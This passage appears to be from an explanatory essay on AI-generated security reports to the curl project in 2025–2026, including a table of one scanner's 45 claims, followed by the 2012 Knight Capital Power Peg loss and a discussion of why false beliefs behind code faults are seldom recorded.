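AI tools were finding real bugs in curl while the false reports were still arriving. In 2025, Joshua Rogers used several AI tools to compile a long list of possible problems, which he sent to the project. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison quotes Stenberg as saying he had made 22 fixes from the list. Willison also found 49 completed pull requests that mentioned it.

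By October 2025, the team had also worked through 809 possible issues from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. According to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, about 15% were real problems, which is roughly 120. The rest were false or unimportant, but the team kept working with the people behind both tools. It probably helped that they presented their findings as possible issues rather than emergencies. Aisle's work has since led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group has found in curl.

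On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which the company's OSS Scanner had found. After certain failed uploads, curl released a block of memory but kept a pointer to it. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and, with great difficulty, make curl run it as code.

Like the false HTTP/3 report, Tong's report described a malicious server that corrupts curl's memory through an obscure sequence of events. But Tong's included a packaged environment in which anyone could reproduce the problem, and the team confirmed it within hours.

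In November 2026, the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. These were the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) had found a real problem, but only 5 (11%) were right that it was a vulnerability. How often such a tool is wrong therefore depends on whether a developer is judging its claim that a problem exists or its claim that the problem is a vulnerability. The curl project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of the 45 earlier in the year.

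The completely wrong report advised replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. curl's maintainers noticed, but less expert reviewers on another project could have merged the change as a security fix.

### curl in late 2026

Stenberg writes that made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, but the workload has grown. In April, curl was receiving a security report every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. By November, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had paid for between 2019 and July 2025. Stenberg explains in *curl 8.23.0* that the core team that assesses the reports has six members.

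The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. Since 26 October, it has asked people to submit less serious reports in public, partly so that others can help assess them. Reviewers now spend much of their effort deciding how serious a real problem is, and less on checking whether the code exists.

This improvement may not be widespread. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, another platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March. Most were false positives or low-quality AI findings. Better models probably account for much of the change at curl, but ending the rewards may also have driven away the people who sent the worst reports.

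### Knight Capital and the code nobody used

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes the sequence of events.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but didn't delete. A flag, or yes/no setting, on an incoming order could still activate it. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

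In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old flag to activate it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody reviewed the work. When orders with the flag reached that server on 1 August, Power Peg ran and kept sending orders because its check for completed orders no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, it made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

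Before the market opened, Knight missed a warning. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. During the incident, Knight made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Power Peg was still on those servers too, and further orders activated it there.

Nobody used Power Peg, but the belief that it couldn't run was false, and checking what the flag did would have shown that. Knight's developers evidently knew about the flag by 2012, since they meant to remove Power Peg before reusing the flag. They later believed wrongly that all eight servers had the new code. Searching the new source code would have supported that belief, but comparing the files on the servers would have disproved it. A coding agent that can see only the repository could make the same mistake.

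### Why the cause is rarely on record

An AI model could contribute to a similar loss by wrongly telling a developer that an old function is unused. Even if the company published a detailed account of the failure, it might leave out the model's claim.

Knight's case is well documented because a regulator investigated a very large loss. Most faults have much shorter records, which describe the code but not what anyone believed about it. curl's security advisories are unusually thorough. They give the type of weakness, the affected versions, the part of curl involved and whether the mistake was specific to C, but Stenberg's description of them doesn't mention what the programmer believed. In his long account of the September flaw, he explains how curl kept the pointer, but not whether somebody thought another function would clear it or simply forgot. Either could have produced the same code.

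Sometimes no evidence remains that a false belief caused a fault. Developers may not keep the chat in which a model told them where something was, and an agent can act on a false belief without stating it. If the fault appears months later, someone can fix it without finding out why the faulty lines were written. A company that knows the reason may prefer not to publish it.

Databases of AI incidents can be too coarse to show what the models got wrong about the code. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) combines false reports to several organisations in a single entry, and its AI-generated summary lists curl among the affected "companies". curl is a group of volunteers and, as Stenberg points out, not a legal entity. The details of the models' errors have to come from the original reports, which are available because curl chose to make them public.
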